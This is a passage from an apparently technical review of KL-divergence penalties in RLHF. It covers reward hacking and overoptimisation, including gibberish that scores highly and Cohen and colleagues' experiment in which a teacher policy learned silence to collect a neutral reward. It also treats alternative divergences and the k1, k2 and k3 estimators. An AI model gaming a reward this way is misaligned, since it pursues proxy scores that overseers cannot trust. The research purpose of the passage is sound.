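If V is light-tailed, a policy whose KL approaches zero cannot improve V, so all of its extra reward comes from error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The formula for the optimal policy also fails here, because its normalising sum Z(x) is infinite. The average KL and the tail of the log-ratios can both look normal, since a response above the threshold of 1,000 has a log-ratio of only 16 nats. So the developer has to sort the rollouts by reward and read the highest-scoring ones.

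The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL both keep growing. A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum and can be only approximately heavy-tailed. In tests, rewards looked mostly light-tailed. The Starling reward model's scores for 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat were close to a normal distribution, though it was unclear whether its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were light-tailed.

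The optimal policy's average V provably grows without limit as β approaches zero if X and V are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution. Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample without it, in which V follows a standard normal distribution, and X has a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The error X averages zero at every value of V. As one selects responses with higher and higher U, their average V levels off at 1 (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0), because nearly all the extreme scores belong to responses with a V of at most 1 and a large error.

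Bounding each response's reward removes the heavy tail. Limiting only the average would still allow huge scores on rare responses. A bound can distort tasks where extreme outcomes matter, such as trading, and it does not make the text fluent. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's KL can be at most 1/β, because the penalty for a larger divergence would exceed the whole range of the reward. That limit is 50 nats at β = 0.02 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001, either of which is more than enough to allow a repetitive loop.

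### The penalty compared with early stopping

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as a policy trains against an imperfect reward. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with the gold model and used them to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

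The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d = √KL, and a and b as fitted constants, the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (a − b log d).

The fitted curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where its derivative is zero. The score returns to its starting level at d = e^(a/b), which is e times as far. In terms of KL, the entire gain is lost when the divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. If the score peaked at 20 nats, the gain would be gone at about 148 nats.

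Gao and colleagues then varied the KL coefficient, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The coefficient did not change the gold score at a given KL. A penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping early would have done. The proxy score at that divergence was higher with the penalty, so the proxy overstated quality by more. They therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. They warn that the result may be very sensitive to other settings, and PPO's own limit on each update was active in every run.

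Later work supports the shape of the curve but is less clear about the value of the penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. A correction for response length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the size of the preference dataset, so a developer cannot use the amount of data to calculate a safe divergence.

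*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a more favourable result for the penalty. After a search for the best coefficient, training with a KL penalty raised win rates from 12.8% to 16.9% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 20.6% to 27.6% at 1.5 billion and from 26.3% to 52.8% at 3 billion. Training without regularisation usually brought only a modest improvement. A tuned penalty can therefore work better than no penalty, but the result does not show whether an unpenalised run stopped at its best point would have done as well.

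Neither per-token KL nor the tail of per-response KL shows where the gold score peaks. Finding the peak requires a judgment of quality independent of the reward model, so developers have to read samples from successive checkpoints or collect new human comparisons of them.

The reward model itself can also become more cautious. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the KL penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary reward model. With a reward model trained to avoid overestimates, the policy did better without the penalty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious reward from a distribution of possible scores:

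r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

Suppose half the reward models in a group give a string a score of 5 and the other half give it 0. The average is 2.5, but at β = 0.5 the cautious reward is 0.35. A large β brings the cautious reward close to the average, and a small β brings it close to the lowest score. The method lowers the reward only when the models disagree, so it does nothing about gibberish that they all overrate equally.

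### Other divergences as remedies

Another approach keeps the reward and changes the measure of distance. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α > 1, is

D_α(π‖π_ref) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_{y∼π_ref}[(π(y)/π_ref(y))^α].

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the reverse KL as α approaches 1, and larger values of α give more weight to responses whose probability has risen most. In the example with 1% gibberish, the KL is 0.94 nats but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 90.8. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, proved that limiting this divergence keeps the average reward finite under a class of heavy-tailed rewards for which a KL limit fails. They also tested it with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks that search for high-scoring tokens. In both tests, higher orders reduced extreme rewards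 and kept the proxy reward closer to the true reward than KL did.

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (π/π_ref)² over the reference model's text, minus 1. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds it to the KL penalty and uses it to bound the effect of reward errors. If a reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's text is e, its average error on the policy's text is at most e · √(1 + χ²). With e = 0.1 and χ² = 8, the average error cannot exceed 0.3, whatever the shape of the tail.

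At the optimum under a KL penalty, the ratio π/π_ref grows exponentially with reward, while under a χ² penalty it grows only linearly. No realistic reward could therefore raise a string's probability from e⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1% under χ², but rare, useful behaviour also becomes harder to learn. Raising an answer format from 1% to 99% of responses takes a reward advantage of about 9β under KL and 198β under χ².

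*Correlated Proxies* (2024) applied χ² regularisation to language models by adding a term that uses the ratio π_θ/π_ref, whereas the KL term uses the ratio's logarithm. The ratio can be too large for a standard 32-bit floating-point number. For example, a gibberish response with a log-ratio of 95.4 nats has a ratio of about 3 × 10⁴¹, so an implementation that computes whole-response ratios would need to limit them.

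The Rényi and χ² divergences treat steady loops differently. If a policy always writes the same loop, and the reference model's log-probability for it is −10 nats, the Rényi divergence is 10 nats at every order, the same as the KL. The χ² divergence is about 22,000, so a χ² penalty on the loop is far larger, but it is just as large for any other fixed text that is equally improbable under the reference model. Some alternatives are weaker than KL even against gibberish. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses a broad family of divergences that includes total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of responses. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so a penalty of β times this distance is at most β, however improbable the text.

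### Bad behaviour that an imitator does not rule out

All these measures compare the policy with the reference model, which only imitates human writing. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this weakens the guarantee. Suppose people never take some action, but a model that imitates them takes it 1% of the time. A policy identical to the imitator has a KL of zero from it, but an infinite KL from the people. Training makes the imitator give probability to what people do, but does not force it to exclude everything they would never do.

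Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of all possible computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts human behaviour well, and choose a simple event that has not yet happened.
2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until that event and then switches to maximising the reward.
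3. The second program is longer by a fixed number of bits, Δ, so its initial weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
4. Past data cannot separate the two programs, because they have made identical predictions so far.
5. After the event, the imitator therefore still gives reward-maximising behaviour a share of at least about 2^(−Δ), and a policy can adopt that behaviour for a one-off cost of about Δ · log 2 nats.

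If the switch took 30 bits to describe, it would add about 21 nats to the KL divergence, whether the episode lasted a hundred tokens or a million. More training data barely helps, because the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex extremely slowly as data is added.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model. A policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and the Mixtral 8x7B base model played the student and also served as the reference. The reward was the positivity of the student's replies, from 0 to 1. They found a fixed KL coefficient hard to tune because either the reward overwhelmed it or the policy never learned. Instead, they built a policy that could not exceed a set total KL for each 256-token episode.

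With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and each empty reply was scored as neutral, which earned 0.5. The first few silences used much of the KL budget, but they made further silence more likely under Mixtral, so continuing added little KL. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. With a budget of 10 nats, it moved towards silence but could not sustain it. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the base model over the 20-nat policy 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat policy 84.7% of the time.

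A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the reference model does once in 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. Lengthening the episodes without changing the total budget lowered the average KL per token, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. As with loops, the per-token KL is high at the start and low afterwards, and the behaviour is obvious from the transcript.

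The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral readily continued silence, which is a simple pattern, but the experiment did not test whether reward-maximising policies are simple in general, as the theorem also requires. Real language models are also far from ideal Bayesian imitators. Limiting total variation instead of KL would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of trusted people.

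One proposed remedy is a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of human behaviour that remains plausible. Suppose three plausible models assign silence a probability of one in a hundred, one in a thousand and one in a million. A policy certain to choose silence has a KL of 5.6 nats from the average of the three models and 13.8 nats from their minimum. If one of the plausible models describes the trusted people correctly, a policy's KL from the cautious reference is at least as large as its KL from those people, so a limit on the first also limits the second.

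The minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. There is not yet a practical way to compute such a reference for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where errors could be catastrophic, because the group might not include the one model that would have ruled out the bad behaviour.

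## Choosing a formula to estimate KL from samples

Training code can only estimate the KL divergence between two models' responses, and a poor estimate can hide real drift or show drift that has not happened. The common formulas, k1, k2 and k3, use only the probabilities that the two models assign to each sampled token. More accurate methods also use the probabilities of other tokens at the same position, which takes more memory.

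### Why the exact value is out of reach

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, the size that *TROLL* (2025) uses in its calculations, there are about 4 × 10¹⁰³ possible 20-token responses. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that fast exact methods exist for some very simple language models, but they do not expect any for neural networks.

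The exact divergence at a single position is easy to compute because each model already produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The main obstacle is memory. At four bytes per number, the full distributions for a 5,000-token response take about 3 GB per model, while the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens alone take 20 KB. A program that only monitors the divergence can process a few positions at a time and discard the distributions, but one that trains on it has to keep them or compute them again.

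The KL sum adds little arithmetic. The model's last layer already multiplies d pairs of numbers and adds the products to score each token, where d is often in the thousands. The KL sum needs only a few more operations per token, so Amini and colleagues find that it does not change how the total running time grows.

### Definitions and a worked example

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, set out the formulas that most training code now uses. Let r = π_ref(v | s)/π_θ(v | s) for a sampled token v. Then

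k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)²/2

k3 = r − 1 − log r.

k1 is simply the log-ratio. Its average over the policy's own tokens is the reverse KL by definition, so it is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average. But it can be positive or negative for a single token, and these values largely cancel, which makes it noisy. Squaring the log-ratio, as k2 does, removes the negative values but introduces a bias. k3 is unbiased and never negative.

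Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens. In the table, each average weights the tokens by the policy's probabilities.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | – |
| r | 0.714 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.207 |
| k1 | 0.336 | −0.405 | −0.693 | 0.0851 | 0.1529 |
| k2 | 0.057 | 0.082 | 0.240 | 0.0801 | 0.0030 |
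| k3 | 0.051 | 0.095 | 0.307 | 0.0851 | 0.0058 |

The true KL is 0.0851 nats. k1 has about 27 times the variance of k3, so a developer using k1 would need about 27 times as many independent tokens for the same precision.

k2 has the lowest variance, but its average is 6% too low. For fewer than about 110 tokens, its lower noise outweighs this bias and k2 has a smaller mean squared error than k3. A training batch usually contains many thousands of tokens, and averaging over them reduces the noise but not the bias.

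The bias of k2 is small only when the two models are close. If d is the log-ratio, then k3 = d²/2 − d³/6 + …, where the first term is k2 and the remaining terms are negligible only when d is small. In the earlier example where training raised a nonsense token's probability from one in a million to one half, the true KL at that position was 6.2 nats, but k2 averages 43. A developer who compared k2 with a target meant for KL would overestimate the policy's drift by a factor of seven.

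### How k3 reduces the noise

k3 is k1 plus the term r − 1. The average of r over the policy's tokens is

Σ_v π_θ(v | s) · π_ref(v | s)/π_θ(v | s) = Σ_v π_ref(v | s) = 1,

provided that the policy gives some probability to every token that the reference model can produce. The added term therefore averages zero and leaves the expected value unchanged. In the example, 0.7 × 0.714 + 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.

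k3 cannot be negative because log r ≤ r − 1 for every positive r. The line r − 1 touches the curve log r at r = 1, and the curve bends downward, so it lies below the line everywhere else. k3 is the vertical gap between them, and it is zero only when the two models give the token the same probability.

The added term reduces noise because it tends to be high when k1 is low. Statisticians call such a term a control variate. Amini and colleagues prove that the covariance of k1 and r − 1 is

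−KL(π_θ‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π_θ).

In the example, the covariance of k1 and r is −0.0851 − 0.0920 = −0.1772. The variance of k3 is the variance of k1, plus the variance of r, plus twice the covariance, or 0.1529 + 0.2071 − 0.3543 = 0.0058, allowing for rounding.

The same calculation shows that k3 has a lower variance than k1 only if the variance of r is less than twice the sum of the forward and reverse KL. A weight other than 1 on the added term, r − 1, can lower the variance further. In the example, k1 + 0.855 · (r − 1) has a variance of 0.0014, a quarter of that of k3. However, the best weight depends on both distributions, and only a weight of 1 guarantees a non-negative estimate. Schulman chose 1 because it gives that guarantee without further calculation.

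### When k3 is worse than k1

The ratio r becomes huge if the policy samples a token that it considers very unlikely but the reference model considers likely. The formulas then give very different values for the same token:

| Log-ratio (k1) | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0048 |
| −0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0052 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| −10 | 50 | 22,015 |

Gibberish that the policy now favours appears at the top of the table, where k3 is well behaved and only about 1 nat lower than k1. The problems with k3 occur at the bottom, for text that the policy has almost stopped writing.

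Suppose the reference model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, while the policy gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The true KL is 0.685 nats. For the common token, k1 is 0.692 and k3 is 0.193. For the rare one, r is 500, k1 is −6.2 and k3 is 493. Both formulas average to the true KL, but the variance is 0.048 for k1 and 242 for k3.

A sample of 100 tokens misses the rare token 90% of the time, and the k3 average is then 0.193, less than a third of the true value. If the rare token appears once, the k3 average jumps to 5.1, while the k1 average only falls to 0.62. A training log would show a low, steady divergence with occasional spikes, even though the policy had not changed.

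Schulman compared the formulas on pairs of normal distributions and concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for both k2 and k3. With a true KL of 0.5, it was 2 times the true value for k1, 1.73 times for k2 and 1.7 times for k3, and k2 was 25% too high on average.

The advantage of k3 over k1 was already shrinking at a KL of 0.5, and it disappears at a slightly higher KL. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means that differ by μ, the true KL is μ²/2, the variance of k1 is μ² and the variance of k3 is exp(μ²) − 1 − μ². The two variances are equal at a KL of about 0.63. At a KL of 4.5, the standard deviation is 3 for k1 and 90 for k3.

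Most single tokens have a KL far below 0.63 nats, but the KL of whole responses is often higher. Developers should therefore apply k3 to each token and add the results, instead of applying it once to the ratio of whole-response probabilities. The two methods give the same result for k1 but not for k3. If a response consists of token B twice, the two k3 values add up to 0.19, but applying k3 once to the whole-response ratio, r = 1.5² = 2.25, gives 0.44.

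The difference grows quickly with length. For a 50-token response, with each token drawn independently from the three-token example, the true KL is 4.26 nats. The standard deviation of a single-response estimate is 0.54 with k3 applied per token, 2.8 with k1, and about 111 with k3 applied to the whole response.

Amini and colleagues observed this failure in a real model. Their reference was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews, and their policy was a copy trained further to write positive ones. They sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts of 2 to 8 tokens. The KL was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, but k3 on whole responses gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54.

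They attribute the low average to numerical instability in computing r, and the noise to rare negative reviews that were likely under the original model but not under the policy. They also tried the best weight for the added term, as estimated from 1,000 samples. The standard deviation was again 0.16, so the term had no measurable benefit at the level of whole responses.

### Negative estimates

A negative k1 for one token is normal. In the three-token example this happens 30% of the time. The average of k1 over 10 independent tokens is still negative 23% of the time, and over 100 tokens about 2% of the time.

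When the models are very close, the average can be negative even over a larger sample. In Schulman's example with a KL of 0.005, the average over 400 samples is negative 16% of the time. A developer should therefore compare the average with its standard error, calculated from the variation between responses because tokens in the same response are not independent.

If the average stays negative over many batches by more than this error allows, either the tokens did not come from the distribution that the program scored, the program computed one of the probabilities incorrectly, or the code has a sign error.

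The share of tokens with very negative log-ratios provides another check. Since r averages 1 over the policy's own tokens, at most a fraction e^(−a) of them can have r of e^a or more. So, on average, no more than 0.7% of tokens can have a log-ratio of −5 or lower. A higher share over a large sample points to the same kinds of fault, possibly before the average log-ratio turns negative.

k2 and k3 cannot reveal such a fault by turning negative, because they never do. A developer who trains with k3 should still log k1, which costs nothing extra because k3 already requires the log-ratio.

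### Summing over the vocabulary along sampled responses

With enough computer memory, a program can remove the noise from the choice of each token by sampling a response as usual, computing the exact KL divergence at every position and adding the results. Amini and colleagues call this a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, after a statistical technique that replaces a random quantity with its average given some known information, in this case the text so far. The estimate is unbiased and never negative.

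In the three-token example, the program would get exactly 0.0851 at every position. Estimates from real responses still vary somewhat, because the divergence at later positions depends on which earlier tokens the policy sampled. In the film-review experiment, the new estimator gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11, while k1's standard deviation was 0.16. The new estimator had roughly half the variance, so it needed about half as many responses for the same precision. With ten responses per prompt, the standard deviations were 0.03 for the new estimator and 0.05 for k1.

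Amini and colleagues state a theorem that the position-by-position sum never has higher variance than k1, but a small example contradicts it. Suppose the policy writes A or B, each with probability 0.5, and then always stops. The reference model starts with A with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.75, and it always stops after A but stops after B with probability 1/3. The reference model therefore gives the complete responses "A" and "B" a probability of 0.25 each, so k1 is always log 2 = 0.693 and has zero variance. The position-by-position sum is 0.144 for "A" and 1.242 for "B", so it has the same average as k1 but a higher variance.

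The proof treats the errors at different positions as if they came from independent responses, but in this example they cancel exactly within each response. Such cancellation is probably uncommon in practice. In the film-review experiment, the new estimator had the lowest standard deviation of those tested.

It also helped during training. Amini and colleagues used the corresponding estimate of the KL gradient, which describes how the divergence changes with the model's parameters, and repeated the run five times. Reward and KL varied much less between runs than with the k1 version. They then trained 18 models with each method, at KL coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1, and looked for models that no other model beat on both reward and KL. The new method produced 76% of these models, and 95% of those with a KL below 5. The experiment used a small model and a sentiment classifier as the reward, and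 it did not measure the quality of the text.

### Using only the most likely tokens

Summing over only the k most likely tokens, and ignoring or approximating the rest, takes less compute. The simplest version discards the other tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities in each distribution to add up to 1. In the three-token example, keeping only A and B gives 0.054 instead of 0.0851, because rescaling removes any difference in the total probability the two models give to the discarded tokens.

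*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) warns that this rescaled version changes the training objective as well as reducing computation. The paper used the method to train a component that predicts GPT-2's output from its intermediate layers. Keeping 256 tokens reduced peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 GB and made training 1.59 times as fast, but the final-layer KL rose from 0.043 to 0.054.

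Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, avoid the bias by sampling from the discarded tokens. Their method works as follows:

1. Take the k tokens that the policy considers most likely.
2. Add up their terms in the KL formula without rescaling.
3. Draw one extra token from the rest of the vocabulary, in proportion to the policy's probabilities.
4. Multiply its log-ratio by the total probability of the rest, and add the result.

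In the three-token example with k = 1, the exact part is 0.7 × 0.336 = 0.236, and the remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.3. The estimate is 0.236 − 0.3 × 0.405 = 0.114 if the extra token is B and 0.028 if it is C. B is twice as likely as C, so the average is 0.0851. The variance is 0.0017, less than a third of that of k3. The method reduces to k1 when k = 0 and is exact when k equals the vocabulary size.

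For reverse KL, the k tokens should be the policy's most likely ones. The exact part of the estimate will then include a nonsense token that the policy now writes half the time. Using the reference model's most likely tokens instead would leave that token out, and without the extra sampled token, the estimate would miss most of the divergence.

Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine, using a moving average of the policy's own past parameters as the reference model. Accuracy averaged over seven sets of questions was 34.8% with k3 and 36.4% with the top-k estimate of reverse KL. A top-k version of forward KL reached 42.3%, and with k = 32 it reached 42.2% without the extra sampled token. When k3 is a loss term, its gradient is on average that of forward KL, so k3 and the top-k forward version train towards the same goal, and the 7.5-point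 gain came from the better estimate. The top-k reverse version reached 42.5% when Zhang and Ba added a term that moves some probability to less likely tokens. These scores do not measure whether the text became more fluent.

*TROLL*, which limits how far a policy can move in one update, bounds the error from leaving tokens out. It keeps 256 of the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary, and the rest hold at most 0.00001 of the probability. If the approximate KL at a position is 0.05 nats, the true value is at most 0.0508. That is accurate enough for a limit on each token, but errors of up to 0.00076 nats per token could add up to 3.8 nats over a 5,000-token response.

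Computing KL over only the k most likely tokens (top-k) does not always save time. *JuDi* (2026), which uses KL to compare the predictions of a smaller and a larger model during text generation, found the full-vocabulary sum 1.8 times as fast as the fastest top-k version, because finding the most likely tokens took longer than adding up all the terms. The main reason to use top-k methods is therefore to save memory.

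### The sampling condition

k1, k2 and k3 all require the tokens to come from the distribution that the program scores as the policy. The documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* warns that k3 on tokens from any other source is still non-negative but no longer estimates the KL in either direction.

Ordinary training can break this condition, because programs often update the policy several times on the same rollouts. Suppose the policy in the three-token example was identical to the reference model when it generated its rollouts, and an update then changed its probabilities to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). On the old tokens, the new policy's k1 averages −0.092 and its k3 averages 0.115, although the true KL is 0.0851. Only the k1 average is visibly wrong, because KL can't be negative.

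Multiplying each token's estimate by an importance weight corrects this. The weight is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the distribution that generated it. Here the weights are 1.4 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.5 for C, and they restore the average of both k1 and k3 to 0.0851. These weights cannot fully correct for restricted sampling, such as top-p, because some tokens never appear in the rollouts.

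Common PPO code makes a related approximation, according to Amini and colleagues. It applies the importance weight but takes the log-ratio from the older policy that generated the rollouts, π_old. The result leaves out the last term of

KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π_θ}[log π_old(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] + KL(π_θ‖π_old).

In the example, π_old equals π_ref, so the code would compute a divergence of zero. The error is small as long as each round of updates changes the policy only slightly.

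Summing over the full vocabulary avoids part of the problem, because it weights every possible next token by the current policy's probability, regardless of which token the rollout contains. But the preceding text still comes from the rollout. If an older policy generated it, the sum gives exact divergences at positions the current policy might rarely reach, and estimating the divergence over whole responses requires importance weights for the preceding text.

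## Putting the KL estimate in the reward or in the loss

An accurate estimate of the KL divergence can still train the policy in the wrong direction, because training follows the gradient of the divergence. That gradient has two parts. Subtracting the estimate from the reward gives one part, and differentiating the estimate as a loss term gives the other. With k1, the reward part is the whole gradient of reverse KL, and the loss part averages to zero. With k3, neither part alone is the gradient of reverse KL, and using k3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference model.

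### The two parts of the gradient

Take a single position in a response, and let k(v) be the estimate for token v. Its average is Σ_v π_θ(v | s) · k(v). Both factors depend on the model's parameters, so the product rule gives two sums:

∇E[k] = Σ_v π_θ(v | s) · ∇k(v) + Σ_v k(v) · ∇π_θ(v | s).

Because ∇π_θ = π_θ · ∇log π_θ, the second sum is also an average over the policy's tokens:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π_θ].

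The first term covers the change in each token's estimate, and the second covers the change in how often the policy samples each token. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) both start from this split. Automatic differentiation cannot follow the random choice of a token, so an estimate in the loss contributes only E[∇k]. An estimate in the reward is a fixed number that multiplies ∇log π_θ, as any reward does, so it contributes only E[k · ∇log π_θ].

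The derivations below also use the fact that ∇log π_θ averages to zero over tokens sampled from the policy. The average is Σ_v ∇π_θ(v | s), the gradient of the sum of all token probabilities. This gradient is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

### Five combinations of estimator and placement

With k1 in the reward, the update is correct. The reference model is frozen, so ∇k1 = ∇log π_θ, which averages to zero. The reward placement therefore loses nothing by omitting E[∇k1], and what remains is the full gradient of reverse KL at that position:

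∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = E[log(π_θ/π_ref) · ∇log π_θ].

k1 in the loss keeps only the term that averages to zero. The reference model disappears from the update altogether, so the penalty adds noise and does not restrain the policy.

k2 in the loss gives

∇k2 = log(π_θ/π_ref) · ∇log π_θ,

whose average is again the gradient of reverse KL. The value of k2 is biased, but its gradient is not.

For k3 in the loss, the gradient of r is −r · ∇log π_θ and the gradient of −log r is ∇log π_θ, so

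∇k3 = (1 − r) · ∇log π_θ.

The 1 contributes nothing on average. The rest is −Σ_v π_ref · ∇log π_θ, the gradient of forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π_θ). Tang and Munos use the opposite naming and call this direction "reverse".

The result for k3 in the reward follows by subtraction. Since k3 averages to the reverse KL, its two parts must add up to the gradient of reverse KL. Removing the loss part leaves

E[k3 · ∇log π_θ] = ∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π_θ).

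The minus sign means that training also tries to increase the forward KL.

The earlier three-token example shows the difference. The policy gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reference model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In each case the update is an average of a coefficient times ∇log π_θ. The table lists the coefficient and the resulting gradient for each token's logit. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive gradient lowers the token's probability.

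| | Coefficient | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −log r | 0.176 | −0.098 | −0.078 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | −log r | 0.176 | −0.098 | −0.078 |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − r | 0.200 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| k3 in the reward | r − 1 − log r | −0.024 | 0.002 | 0.022 |

The policy already writes A too often. Putting k1 in the reward corrects this, as does putting k2 or k3 in the loss, but putting k3 in the reward makes A even more common and C rarer.

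Token C shows why. The reference model gives C twice the probability that the policy does, so the penalty should raise the policy's probability of C. k1 is −0.69 for this token, and subtracting it from the reward gives the policy a bonus for sampling C. k3 is never negative. It is 0.31 for C, so sampling C reduces the reward, and by more than sampling A, where k3 is 0.05. k2 has the same problem when used in the reward.

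The push away from the reference model grows as the policy drifts. For the earlier token with a probability of 0.5 under the reference model and 0.001 under the policy, k1 was −6.2 and k3 was 493. At β = 0.05, sampling the token adds 0.31 to the reward with k1 but subtracts 24.6 with k3, far more than a reward of 1 for a correct answer could offset. The k3 penalty makes the token even rarer under the policy, which in turn increases the penalty.

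Tang and Munos point out that k3 in the loss regularizes the policy only because of the term r − 1, which Schulman added to reduce noise. The estimate k1 + λ(r − 1) is unbiased for any weight λ, but when it is used as a loss, its gradient is λ times that of forward KL. In the three-token example, the estimate was least noisy at λ = 0.855. Using this value in the loss would weaken the penalty by 14.5% without any change to β.

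### What k3 in the loss does to gibberish

The coefficient of k3 in the loss is 1 − r, which cannot exceed 1 however improbable the token is under the reference model. With k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss, the coefficient is the log-ratio, −log r, which has no upper limit. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes k3 in the loss as a first-order approximation of the correct gradient, since −log r ≈ 1 − r when r is close to 1. When r is far from 1, the approximation is too weak for tokens that the policy overuses and too strong for those it has almost stopped producing.

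Suppose the policy gives a nonsense token a probability of one half, and the token appears in a rollout with a GRPO advantage of 1, meaning that the rollout scored one standard deviation above its group's average. At β = 0.04, the net coefficient that reinforces the token is:

| Reference probability of the token | Log-ratio | With k3 in the loss | With k2 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 13.1 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
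| One in a trillion | 26.9 | 0.96 | −0.08 |

With k2, the penalty eventually outweighs the reward, and training makes the token less likely. The k3 penalty is at most 0.04, so the update reinforces the token in both rows.

The optimal policy also changes. For a forward-KL penalty, Tang and Munos give it as

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y)/(λ* − r(y)),

where r(y) is the reward and λ* is a number chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Consider a choice between an ordinary token and a nonsense token with a reference probability of one in a million, at β = 0.05. Under reverse KL, the two become equally likely when the nonsense earns 0.69 more reward. Under forward KL, a difference of 0.1 is enough. If the reference probability falls to one in a trillion, the required difference doubles to 1.38 under reverse KL but stays at 0.1 under forward KL.

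k3 in the loss therefore provides much weaker protection against high-scoring gibberish than the same β would with k1 in the reward. In practice, a policy can only reinforce text that it samples, and it rarely samples a one-in-a-million token at the start of training. A run can therefore remain fluent for a long time under the weaker penalty.

Forward KL protects variety better. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The gradient on the rare token's logit is −0.007 under reverse KL and −0.499 under forward KL, so k3 in the loss pulls the token back about 70 times as strongly on average. However, this pull comes from rare, very large updates. The coefficient is 0.5 in 999 samples out of 1,000 and −499 in the other. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of this coefficient equals the chi-squared divergence of the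 reference model from the policy, which is about 249 here, compared with a variance of 0.05 for the log-ratio.

They suggest a bounded alternative for developers who want maximum stability. MiniMax trained its language model MiniMax-01 with a loss whose coefficient is π_θ − π_ref, which always lies between −1 and 1. The bound further weakens the protection against gibberish. If a policy gives many nonsense tokens a probability of 0.001 each, the coefficient for each is at most 0.001, whereas its log-ratio against a reference probability of one in a billion is 13.8.

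### Effects on later tokens

These derivations cover one position at a time, but the choice of a token also affects the divergence of everything after it. Write d_t for the log-ratio of the token at position t. Tang and Munos give the gradient for a whole response as

∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = E[Σ_t (d_t + d_{t+1} + … + d_T) · ∇log π_θ(y_t)].

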